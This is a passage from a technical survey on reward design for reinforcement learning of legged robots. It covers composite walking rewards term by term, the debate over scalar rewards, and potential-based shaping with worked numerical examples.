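Dugar and colleagues wanted their robot to reach a position and also face the right way. They found separate rewards for position and heading extremely difficult to tune, because one tended to dominate and the robot would stop and then turn. They replaced both with a single distance. They imagined a circle of points fixed around the robot and a matching circle around the target, and measured the average squared distance between corresponding points. For small angles, this equals

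d² + R²θ²

where d is the distance to the target, θ is the error in heading in radians and R is the radius of the circle. With a radius of one metre, an error of 0.3 radians costs as much as being 0.3 metres away. With half that radius, it costs as much as being 0.15 metres away. A radius is easier to choose than a pair of weights, but it still sets a price for heading in terms of distance. The full reward also had terms for posture, arm position, the placing of the feet and smooth, efficient motion.

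Position rewards generally need extra shaping. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) notes that earlier work with them needed a lot of it to get smooth motion. *Prepare to Turn* (2026) points out that when a robot has to pass through several targets in a row, a policy trained to stop at one target may slow down at each of them, because stopping was part of how the reward defined success.

Irpan, by contrast, writes that making a reward function "isn't that difficult", and that the difficulty is making one that encourages the wanted behaviour and is still learnable. The additions by Rudin and colleagues partly support him. The early reward for moving towards the target only helped the robot to learn, and they could remove it later. The penalty for standing still corrected a side effect of the discount, which their algorithm needed for stability. But the one-second period and the penalties for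 hard footfalls had to stay, because a robot that leaps at the target and crashes can also be in the right place at the right time. These choices make up for what the position criterion leaves out, and they would be needed even if a robot could easily learn from that criterion.

### Whether one number is enough

All these rewards are combined into one number, and researchers disagree about whether one number can represent an objective with several parts. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a win-loss reward, although earlier researchers had treated these as separate problems. Silver, Singh and colleagues write that a single number can also represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

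Another example from Silver and colleagues is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, which a person might judge by occasional inspection. The robot gets a single number only because that person has decided how to weigh clean plates against a dirty floor. They also suggest that intelligence could arise from a reward as simple as +1 for each round pebble collected. This claim is about which abilities would appear, and it doesn't help an engineer who wants one particular gait.

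Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a game like Go may have one clear objective, but less restricted tasks usually have several that conflict. They point out that weighted sums can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a fast gait scores 10 for speed and 0 for smoothness, a smooth gait scores 0 and 10, and a balanced gait scores 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced gait always totals 4 and at least one of the others totals 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the balanced gait the best. A designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which would select the balanced gait. That reward is still one number, so the example counts only against weighted sums.

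Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. An owner might want to minimize the robot's risk of falling and consider speed only when choosing between equally safe gaits. With any finite penalty for a fall, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a slightly higher risk.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable reward of the standard kind. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on the earlier history. In one of their examples, a learner has two states and two actions, and must choose a different action in each state. The same problem can be put in terms of feet. A robot takes two steps and may start with either foot, but it must not use the same foot twice. Suppose the state records only whether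 this is the first or second step:

- Left then right earns the reward for left on the first step plus the reward for right on the second.
- Right then left earns the other two rewards.
- Left then left and right then right use the same four rewards, paired differently.

The two correct sequences therefore have the same combined return as the two incorrect ones, so the correct sequences can't both have higher returns than both incorrect ones. The problem disappears if the state also records which foot moved last, because the designer can then reward a change of foot. A walking robot's state normally includes the positions of its legs, so this example isn't an obstacle in practice.

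The paper also shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This result bears more directly on robots, because a simulator and a real floor are different environments. Abel and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a reward whenever one exists, but it applies to environments with a finite number of states and needs a precise statement of which policies are acceptable.

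Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that a single-number reward can't express most tasks in three classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that depend on attitudes to risk. Rewards made up of several numbers can express more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, there is a reward of this kind that characterises it.

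*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a scalar Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences between possible histories if and only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are standard in rational choice theory. The designer must be able to compare any two options, and the preferences must not be circular. Mixing two options with the same third option must not change their order, and for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. Fifth, adding the same first step to two histories must not reverse the preference between them, and may change its strength only by a factor that serves as the discount. The rule about feet breaks the fifth condition because the better second step depends on the first.

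*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that having several aims does not by itself break any of the conditions. A minimum standard can, however. Suppose an owner wants the fastest gait whose average power stays within a limit. A steady gait moves at 1 metre per second and exactly meets the limit, while a quick gait moves at 1.5 metres per second but exceeds it by 10 watts, so the owner prefers the steady gait. Now mix each gait half and half with standing still, which uses 10 watts less than the limit. Both mixtures stay within the limit on average, but the quick one averages 0.75 metres per second and the steady one only 0.5, so the owner now prefers the quick one. No single reward that a learner maximises on average can reproduce this reversal.

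In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) regard the five conditions as one answer among many, because the result depends on what it means to prefer one policy to another. The condition that any two options must be comparable is already demanding for an engineer, who has to decide whether a gait that is 10 per cent faster but slightly louder is better, and do the same for every similar pair. Given all those decisions and the other four conditions, Bowling and colleagues can construct the reward. In practice, engineers choose the terms and weights of a reward first, and discover many of their preferences when they see how the robot walks.

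## A walking reward, term by term

Engineers usually adapt an existing walking reward to their own robot, and many start with the nine-term template that Rudin and colleagues published in 2021. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) notes that most methods still use a composite reward, which combines a term for following commands with others for stability, safety, energy use and motion quality.

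*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) adapts a learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic to legged robots and compares it with the usual algorithm on seven of them. It reuses the existing rewards for the usual algorithm, so its appendix is a good record of common practice. The reward for ANYmal, the robot that Rudin and colleagues used, still has the same nine terms. Perfect tracking of the commanded speed still earns 1 and perfect tracking of the turning rate 0.5, but the weight on collisions has risen from 0.001 to 1.

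### Formulas and weights

Some terms in a walking reward define the task, some guide learning, and some help the learned motion work on a real robot. The table gives the main purpose of ten common terms, with two sets of weights. The first set is from Sabatini and colleagues, for three small four-legged robots, the Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2. The second is from *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), which used one reward for 50 robots with two, four or six legs.

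| Term | Quantity | Small four-legged robots | Fifty robots | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25) | 1.5 | 2 | Task |
| Turning-rate tracking | exp(−(turning error)² / 0.25) | 0.75 | 1 | Task |
| Vertical bounce | (vertical speed)² | −2 | −2 | Task |
| Body roll and pitch | (rate of roll and pitch)² | −0.05 | −0.05 | Task |
| Torque | (torque)², over all joints | −0.0002 | −0.0004 | Transfer |
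| Joint acceleration | (acceleration)², over all joints | −0.00000025 | −0.000005 | Transfer |
| Action rate | (change in action)², over all joints | −0.01 | −3 | Transfer |
| Foot air time | time a foot spends in the air | 0.01 | 3, on any shortfall | Guidance |
| Alive bonus | 1 at every step | none | 0.05, twice | Guidance |
| Fall penalty | 1 if the robot falls | none (−200 on humanoids) | none | Task |

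The small robots' reward sums the joint terms over all joints and the other averages them, so the weights are not directly comparable. On a robot with 12 joints, Bohlinger and Peters penalize the same torques a sixth as much and the same change in the network's output 25 times as much. Their reward has 23 numbered terms. The 13 that the table leaves out are penalties, for example for leaning, bending the joints far from the standing pose, slipping feet and holding the body at the wrong height.

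Bohlinger and Peters multiply every weight by the length of a time step, as Rudin and colleagues did. A second of perfect tracking then earns the same reward regardless of how often the policy acts. The relative weights of the terms don't change.

Both tracking terms follow a bell curve, or Gaussian. A robot at exactly the commanded speed earns the full weight, and one that is 0.2 metres per second too slow or too fast earns 85 per cent of it. It earns 37 per cent at an error of 0.5, the width of the curve, and 2 per cent at an error of 1. Further out, the curve is almost flat. If the command is 2 metres per second, a robot that stands still earns about a ten-millionth of the weight, and one that shuffles forward earns hardly any more.

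Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, found that ANYmal could fail to learn to track high commanded speeds well. They widened the tracking reward's curve in proportion to the commanded speed, so that a robot standing still earns 5 per cent of the reward's weight at any commanded speed.

### One time step in numbers

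Suppose a small four-legged robot has a command to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second. Its gait is gentle but slightly slow: it moves at 0.8 metres per second, each of its 12 joints exerts a torque of 10 newton-metres (Nm), and its body rises at 0.1 metres per second. A second gait reaches the commanded speed exactly, but with torques of 15 Nm and a vertical speed of 0.2. With the weights for small four-legged robots, three of the terms come to:

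| | Gentle gait | Forceful gait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 1.5 × exp(−0.2² / 0.25) = 1.28 | 1.5 × exp(0) = 1.50 |
| Torque | −0.0002 × 12 × 10² = −0.24 | −0.0002 × 12 × 15² = −0.54 |
| Vertical bounce | −2 × 0.1² = −0.02 | −2 × 0.2² = −0.08 |
| Total | 1.02 | 0.88 |

Training would favour the gentle gait, even though it is 20 per cent too slow. With ANYmal's torque weight, which is 20 times smaller, the forceful gait would score higher, at 1.39 to 1.25. The smaller torque weight makes sense for ANYmal, which is about four times as heavy as the A1. If its joints need four times the torque, the squared torques are 16 times as large, and the smaller weight keeps the penalty in a similar range.

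The command was to go straight, so both gaits also earn the full 0.75 for turning rate if neither turns. A robot that stands still earns the same 0.75, but only 0.03 for speed. Its total is about 0.78 before the small penalty for holding itself up, compared with 1.77 for the gentle gait.

The penalty on joint acceleration can be large despite its small weight, because accelerations are large numbers. A joint that reverses from 1 radian per second to −1 in a fiftieth of a second accelerates at 100 radians per second squared. If all 12 joints do this, the penalty is 0.03. If they reverse from 10 to −10 in the same time, it is 3, twice the reward for perfect speed tracking.

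*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) describes a rule of thumb for choosing weights, in which every weight is a power of ten and each non-task term contributes 10 to 100 times less than the task rewards. By that rule, the gentle gait's torque penalty is too large, at almost a fifth of its tracking reward.

### What each term is for

Papers usually group reward terms by subject. *FORGE* (2026), for example, divides its humanoid reward into task, locomotion, gait-shaping and regularisation terms. Terms can also be grouped by purpose. A term specifies the task if the designer would still want it with a perfect learning algorithm and a perfect simulator. Its purpose is to guide learning if a better algorithm would make it unnecessary, and to help the policy transfer to a real robot if a better simulator would.

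Speed and turning rate pass the test for stating the task. The penalties on bounce and roll also pass, though less clearly. Most users want a steady body, but a robot on stairs has to move up and down.

The rewards for four-legged robots have no separate penalty for falling. They don't necessarily need one, because a fall ends the episode and the robot loses all the reward that would have followed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that would have earned 1.77 at every step loses about 177 in discounted future reward. For the humanoids H1 and G1, the reward in Sabatini and colleagues subtracts another 200 for a fall. On the H1, that penalty equals the reward for two seconds of perfect tracking.

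Terms that guide learning often describe one particular way of walking. Rudin and colleagues' robot always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low until they tuned the reward weights. They rewarded the time its feet spent in the air to encourage longer steps, which they thought looked better, so this term also reflects their preference. To get Cassie, a two-legged robot, to walk, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

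Guiding terms can carry as much weight as the task. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) gave a weight of 10 to a term for the rhythm of the Go1's footfalls and 5 to speed. A humanoid reward in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a term for keeping the base of the body 0.793 metres above the ground, and another, with a weight of 3, for symmetrical leg movements. The height is not itself the goal, but a robot that stays near it is more likely to discover walking.

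These terms can affect the final gait as well as the speed of learning, because they don't have the potential-based form of extra reward, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. One of the 23 terms in Bohlinger and Peters penalizes the robot whenever a left foot and the matching right foot are both in the air. This discourages hopping, but also fast gaits in which all the feet leave the ground.

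### Terms that make up for the simulator

The action-rate penalty penalises the difference between two successive outputs of the robot's neural network. This difference isn't visible to someone watching the robot, and a policy with jerky outputs may walk well in a simulator. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapidly changing signals to earn more task reward, and that the resulting policies fail on real robots. The usual remedy has been to penalise the change in actions. Filtering the commands also smooths them, but it makes the robot much slower to respond to a push.

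*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) gives similar reasons for other terms. Engineers penalise joint acceleration to reduce jitter and foot impacts to prevent stomping, and they reward air time to stop the feet dragging. A policy that keeps switching its motors between extremes is unsuitable for hardware, even if it scores well in simulation.

Some of these terms were added because earlier policies failed in a particular way. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz found that earlier policies drove a joint to its limit for a single time step, so they added a penalty with a weight of 100. They penalised contact between the calves and the ground because the robot had scraped its calves when walking backwards. They also penalised foot force to protect the hardware. A foot that lands with a force of 500 newtons reduces the reward by 5, as much as perfect speed tracking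 adds in a step. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) does not penalise ordinary steps, only impacts above 1,100 newtons and landings faster than 1.5 metres per second.

Some of these terms would be needed even with a perfect simulator. Hard landings damage a real robot even if the simulator predicts them exactly, and the torque penalty also saves energy. The penalties on joint acceleration and action rate are better examples of terms that compensate for the sim-to-real gap. If the simulator reproduced every delay and limit of the motors, a jerky policy would stumble in simulation too and lose tracking reward, so a separate penalty would be unnecessary.

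Work on improving the simulator supports this account. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) fitted a small set of simulator parameters to the real machines and modelled the electrical and mechanical losses in the motors. The reward then needed only four terms, and the policies worked on real robots without randomised dynamics. On ANYmal, the policies used 32 per cent less energy to carry the robot's weight over a given distance than earlier methods did.

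*Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that could walk on three legs while handling objects with the fourth. The three-legged gait transferred badly from simulation, mainly because the simulated motors had the wrong torque limits. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot, recorded the commanded and actual torques, corrected the limits in the simulator and continued training there. They still rewarded particular gaits.

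The effect of a smoothness term can depend on the simulator. *PhySA* (2026) reports that a reward which made motion smoother in one simulator had no measurable effect in another. The researchers multiplied its weight by 50 to 60 to suit the new simulator, but the difference stayed at about 1 per cent, well within the noise. Further tests suggested that a major cause was how each simulator advances its equations from one time step to the next. A weight copied from a published table may therefore not have the same effect in a different simulator.

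### Clipping the total and phasing in penalties

Penalties cause trouble at the start of training. Suppose an untrained robot is commanded to walk at 1 metre per second but moves forward at only 0.1, while its joints each exert 20 Nm and its body drops at 0.5 metres per second. With the weights for small four-legged robots, it gains 0.06 for speed and loses 0.96 for torque and 0.50 for vertical motion. The total, leaving out the other terms, is −1.40. If the reward is negative like this at every step, training would favour falling immediately.

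One common remedy is to clip the total at zero, so that a step never counts as worse than nothing. Bohlinger and Peters compute the reward in two stages:

total = tracking + c × (0.05 − penalties)

reward = max(total, 0) + c × 0.05

The number c rises from 0 to 1 as the robot improves. The alive bonus of 0.05 appears twice, once inside the clipped total and once outside it. Because of the bonus outside, once c is above zero, the robot earns a positive reward for every step it stays up, even when the penalties outweigh the tracking reward.

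Clipping turns totals of −1.40 and −5 into the same 0, so a robot that thrashes a little less gets no credit until its total rises above zero. Phasing in the penalties avoids most of this problem. At 3 per cent of their full weights, the beginner's penalties come to 0.04 and its total is already positive, so it can learn to move first and to move gently later. Seo and colleagues raise their penalties as episodes get longer, which happens when the robots stay up longer. They write that this makes exploration considerably simpler. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists task weights that rise as well, with the weight for forward speed going from 1 to 3.

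Liang and colleagues suspected that negative rewards had made their training unstable, so they used none. They replaced the energy penalty with a reward that equals 1 when the motors use no power and shrinks towards 0 as power use rises.

### How few terms are enough

Seo and colleagues, whose humanoids learned to walk in 15 minutes, kept their reward below ten terms by adding one only if they found it necessary. It rewards the robot for:

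- following the commanded speed and turning rate
- lifting its feet to a set height
- not having fallen

It penalises the robot for:

- moving its joints far from a default pose
- crossing its feet or turning them out of parallel
- tilting its torso
- changing its actions quickly

The list has no term for torque, joint acceleration or foot air time. With fewer terms, the researchers had fewer weights to tune, so they could test many settings quickly. They used nearly the same reward for two humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, and for three learning algorithms.

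Sabatini and colleagues criticize this approach for relying on task-specific reward engineering, which they say limits its use on new robots. Two humanoids are too few to settle the question, but the longer rewards also have problems. The standard reward for the G1 has 18 weights, and Sabatini and colleagues report that policies with high scores under it did not always move naturally.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, went further and rewarded a four-legged A1 for little more than speed and low energy use:

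r = −20·|v − v*| − s² − ω² − 0.04·P + 20·v*

Here v is the forward speed, v* is the target speed, s is the sideways speed, ω is the turning rate and P is the mechanical power of the motors. The last term is an alive bonus of 20·v*. A robot that stands still loses the same amount for missing the target, so it earns zero. A robot that moves forward at any speed up to the target earns more, unless it wastes a lot of energy. Without the bonus, the reward would be negative at almost every step and the robot would do better to fall.

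The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three speeds and did not specify any gait. At 0.375 metres per second the robot learned to walk, moving one leg at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonal legs moving together, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The same gaits appeared on the physical robot, though at the highest target speed it ran at 1.7 metres per second. In simulation, the learned walk needed about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller with preset gaits, and the trot needed about half as much. The bounce saved only 3 per cent.

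When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term from the reward, the robot tapped its feet rapidly in a way that could burn out real motors. When they kept it, torque, foot slip, joint speed and abrupt commands all declined during training, although the reward had no terms for them. This suggests that several of the usual penalties partly substitute for a penalty on energy use.

A single policy for all speeds was harder to train. When trained directly with this reward, it learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, so Fu and colleagues first had it imitate the three separate policies. Liang and colleagues instead made the weight on energy depend on the commanded speed. Too high a weight made the robot stand still to save power, and too low a weight made it walk inefficiently and unnaturally. The highest weight that still allowed accurate tracking fell as the speed rose. A single policy trained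 with the variable weight walked at low speeds, trotted at high ones, and used less energy than policies trained with a fixed weight.

To find those weights for ANYmal, Liang and colleagues trained 176 policies, one for each combination of 16 speeds and 11 weights. They say that a few speeds would be enough in practice, but that a new robot would need its own preliminary runs. *ECO* (2026) argues that the weight on energy is hard to tune because it has no clear physical meaning. The lighter Go1 also needed safety terms against collisions, extreme joint positions and rapid commands. Liang and colleagues think this was because its motors are strong for its weight.

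Rewards with few terms work partly because the training set-up does some of what extra terms would do. Seo and colleagues end an episode as soon as anything but a foot touches the ground. They add mirror images of the robot's experience to the training data, which encourages symmetrical steps without a reward for symmetry. They also randomise the simulated physics, including the delay before each action takes effect, and push the robot every few seconds.

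Ending the episode at a fall also makes credit assignment easier. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes on the ground until time runs out. The penalties for thrashing would then count against the ten good seconds.

Fu and colleagues ended an episode when the robot's body dropped below 0.28 metres or tilted more than about 23 degrees sideways or 11 degrees forwards or backwards. Their reward therefore needed no terms for height or posture. They kept commands for most joints within 0.4 radians of the standing pose, and within 0.15 radians for the sideways movement of the hips. They also trained on uneven ground, which forced the robot to lift its feet without a reward for doing so. When they trained on flat ground with the same reward, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits.

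## Shaping rewards: when extra reward leaves the goal unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

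Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. If the bicycle rides in a circle 10 metres across, it earns 10 on the half of each lap that brings it closer and loses nothing on the half that takes it back. If the goal is 500 metres away, riding straight there earns 500 and ends the episode. Circling earns as much in 50 laps, and the bicycle can then keep circling to earn more.

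A *shaping reward* is extra reward that guides a learner towards a goal. The idea comes from animal training. A trainer who wants a dog to fetch slippers may first reward it for entering the closet, then only for going near the slippers, then only for picking them up. In his lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) doubts that constantly adjusting rewards in this way is practical for robots. But if the rewards stay fixed, the learner can stop at an intermediate stage. Parr describes a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

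Subtracting 1 for each metre the bicycle moves away from the goal fixes its reward. A lap then earns 10 − 10 = 0, so circling brings no net reward.

### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential:

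F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to any reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof takes a few lines. In an episode of three steps, the extra rewards, each discounted back to the start, are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and for an episode of T steps it is

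γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode starts, so no action can change it. The other term is zero if the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In an episode that never ends, it shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same.

The result also covers policies that are nearly the best, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem. A policy whose return is 1 below the maximum is still exactly 1 below it after shaping.

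A lap of the circle starts and ends in the same place, so with γ = 1 the total extra reward for it is Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. With a discount, the sum is slightly different, and a step can earn extra reward without any progress. If γ is 0.99 and the bicycle stays 100 metres from the goal, it earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 at every step. Over an endless episode, these rewards have a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A bicycle that rides to the goal, where the potential is 0, also collects 100 in extra reward by any route, so staying put earns no more extra reward than arriving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common statement of the theorem on this point by explaining that steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no loop is profitable relative to the original objective.

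### Other kinds of bonus

Ng and colleagues also showed that any extra reward without the potential form changes the best policy in at least one environment, unless it only multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant. Such a reward can still be harmless in other environments. On a one-way track, for example, the bicycle could never lose ground, so a reward of 1 for each metre gained would do no damage. A designer who uses such a bonus has to know enough about the environment to rule out the loops, and the hide-and-seek experiment showed how much a designer can overlook in a physics simulator.

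One alternative is a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that this prevents repeated collection but can still change which route the learner prefers. If a robot gets a single bonus of 5 for passing through a doorway, it will take that route even when another would earn 3 more before the bonus is counted. A bonus at every step is riskier, because the learner may earn more by prolonging the episode.

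Another option is to remove the bonus during training, as Rudin and colleagues did with their early reward for moving towards a target. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2022 algorithm, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, that reduces the shaping reward as training proceeds. By the end the learner is training on the original reward, though what it learned earlier may still affect its final policy.

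### Shaping as a starting guess

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the learner a better starting guess. His proof is for Q-learning, which corrects one of its estimates, called Q-values, after every step.

He compares two learners. One starts with some set of estimates and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but its starting estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, they make the same correction at every step, in proportion to

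r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the original reward, Q is the first learner's estimates, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The two terms in Φ come from the extra reward for the learner with shaping, and from the starting estimates for the other learner. The two sets of estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners behave identically under those rules.

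The equivalence suggests setting Φ(s) to the highest return obtainable from s, because the starting guess is then already right. Designers rarely know that number, but they can estimate it. Klassen describes a grid from the original paper in which each move earns a reward of −1 and goes the intended way 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise in a random direction. Ng and colleagues set each cell's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight moves away had a potential of −10.

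A poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the potential makes the starting estimates too low, it can delay the first success as badly as the goal reward did in the 60-cell corridor.

The algorithms that train walking robots usually work with a *critic*, a network that predicts the return from each state. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its result is better than the critic predicted. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that the shaping reward drops out of this comparison once the critic's predictions have fallen by exactly Φ(s) in every state. Shaping can therefore help such an algorithm only while the critic is inaccurate. The cancellation is exact only if the algorithm handles the ends of episodes correctly and doesn't rescale the rewards, but many implementations do rescale them.

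### The end of an episode

The proof needs the potential of the final state to be zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of what happens otherwise. A learner in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two final states:

| | Original reward | Potential | Reward with shaping, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Goal 2 | 100 | 10 | 109.9 |

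The learner should choose goal 2, but with shaping it chooses goal 1. The same error occurs for any γ above about 0.1. If the episode continued, the learner would lose the 1,000 when it left the high-scoring state, but here the episode ends first. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original choice, with goal 2 worth 100 and goal 1 worth 0.

Grześ applies the rule to every state in which an episode stops, including when time runs out. If the algorithm instead adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed, as Rudin and colleagues did for robots still walking after 20 seconds, it treats the episode as continuing, so the last state can keep its potential.

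The rule has an awkward side effect when potentials are negative. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained a program to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. They set the potential to minus the distance from the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and made it 0 at any final state, including lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava raised the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

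Ending an episode in lava was still not the best policy. Because the extra rewards form a telescoping sum, an episode that ends in lava collects the same discounted extra reward as one that ends at the goal, but only the second also earns the reward for the task. An agent early in training hasn't learned this yet. In the first 500,000 steps, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava when the potential used straight-line distance, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

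For a walking robot, a fall corresponds to the lava. If the potential is minus the body's deviation from an upright posture, a leaning robot gains extra reward when it falls. A potential that is always positive avoids this, because a fall then subtracts the full potential from the robot's reward. In tasks with a goal, however, the potential is also subtracted when the robot reaches the goal.

### What imperfect training finds

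The theorem is about how policies rank, but training seldom finds the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used 160 runs to measure the difference. Their program had no memory and saw only a small square of the grid around it, 7 cells wide in one version and 5 in the other. They chose the main comparisons and statistical tests in advance.

They tried two potentials. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other used the length of the shortest safe path. Both have the same guarantee. In the lava task with the wider view, the program's success rate at the end of training was 76 per cent without shaping, 61 per cent with straight-line distance and 93 per cent with path length. The path potential learned faster than no shaping with either view, though with the wider view the difference was only just statistically significant. The straight-line potential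 had no detectable benefit. Without shaping, the program failed mostly because it didn't find the gap, and only the path potential led it through.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also deliberately repeated the mistake from the bicycle experiment, rewarding any step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal without penalizing steps back. The program didn't learn the task in any of the 20 runs. It could earn a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, whereas reaching the goal was worth less than 1.

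Even the path potential could hurt learning. In an easier task, with the narrower view and a wall in place of the lava, all ten runs without shaping learned, but three of the ten with the path potential went round in loops and never learned. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small rewards for staying far from the goal, like the 1 per step that the bicycle earns at 100 metres. They added a constant to the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

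Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even a perfect potential can fail. They set the potential of each cell in a 25-by-25 grid to the true best return from that cell, so the best action in every cell gave a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action gave less. Q-learning converged quickly when its starting estimates were at or close to zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1. When the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. When they start too low, the first mediocre action it tries looks better than the rest, so it keeps repeating that one.

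Neural networks don't offer an easy way to set the starting estimates, so Müller and Kudenko instead shift the potential by adding a constant to it in every non-final state. This changes the reward for every ordinary step by a fixed amount, and a suitable constant makes good steps look better than the starting estimate and bad ones worse. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, each step carries a penalty of 1, and the agent learned best with a shift that cancelled this penalty. The shift also changes the reward for the last step of an episode, sometimes by a lot. In a version of the grid with a penalty of 1 for every step, the agent in some runs learned to seek out the place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

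They also point out a problem with any smoothly varying potential. When the potential is positive, a step earns a positive reward only if it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. Suppose a robot acts 100 times a second and has a posture score of 0.9 out of 1, and the discount is 0.99. It has to raise its score by more than 0.009 in a single step to earn a positive reward. At that rate it would be perfectly upright within about a ninth of a second, so a robot that straightens up more gently gets a penalty for every step.

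### A test on a humanoid

Parr writes that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". But in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues report that most successful work in robotics relied on ordinary shaping, which doesn't guarantee that the goal stays unchanged. Common walking rewards support their account, since they include such terms for body height and foot air time. Jeon, Heim and colleagues also note that most earlier tests of potential-based shaping used grids or other simple systems.

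Researchers trained a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds, controlling the ten joints of its legs. A baseline reward covered speed, turning rate, effort, smoothness, joint limits and falls. They added three common shaping terms, which rewarded an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres, and legs that were symmetrical and didn't twist. In one version, which they call direct shaping, the robot received each score at every step. In another, it received the change in each score from one step to the next. They ran both versions and the baseline alone ten times each, and compared all three on the baseline reward.

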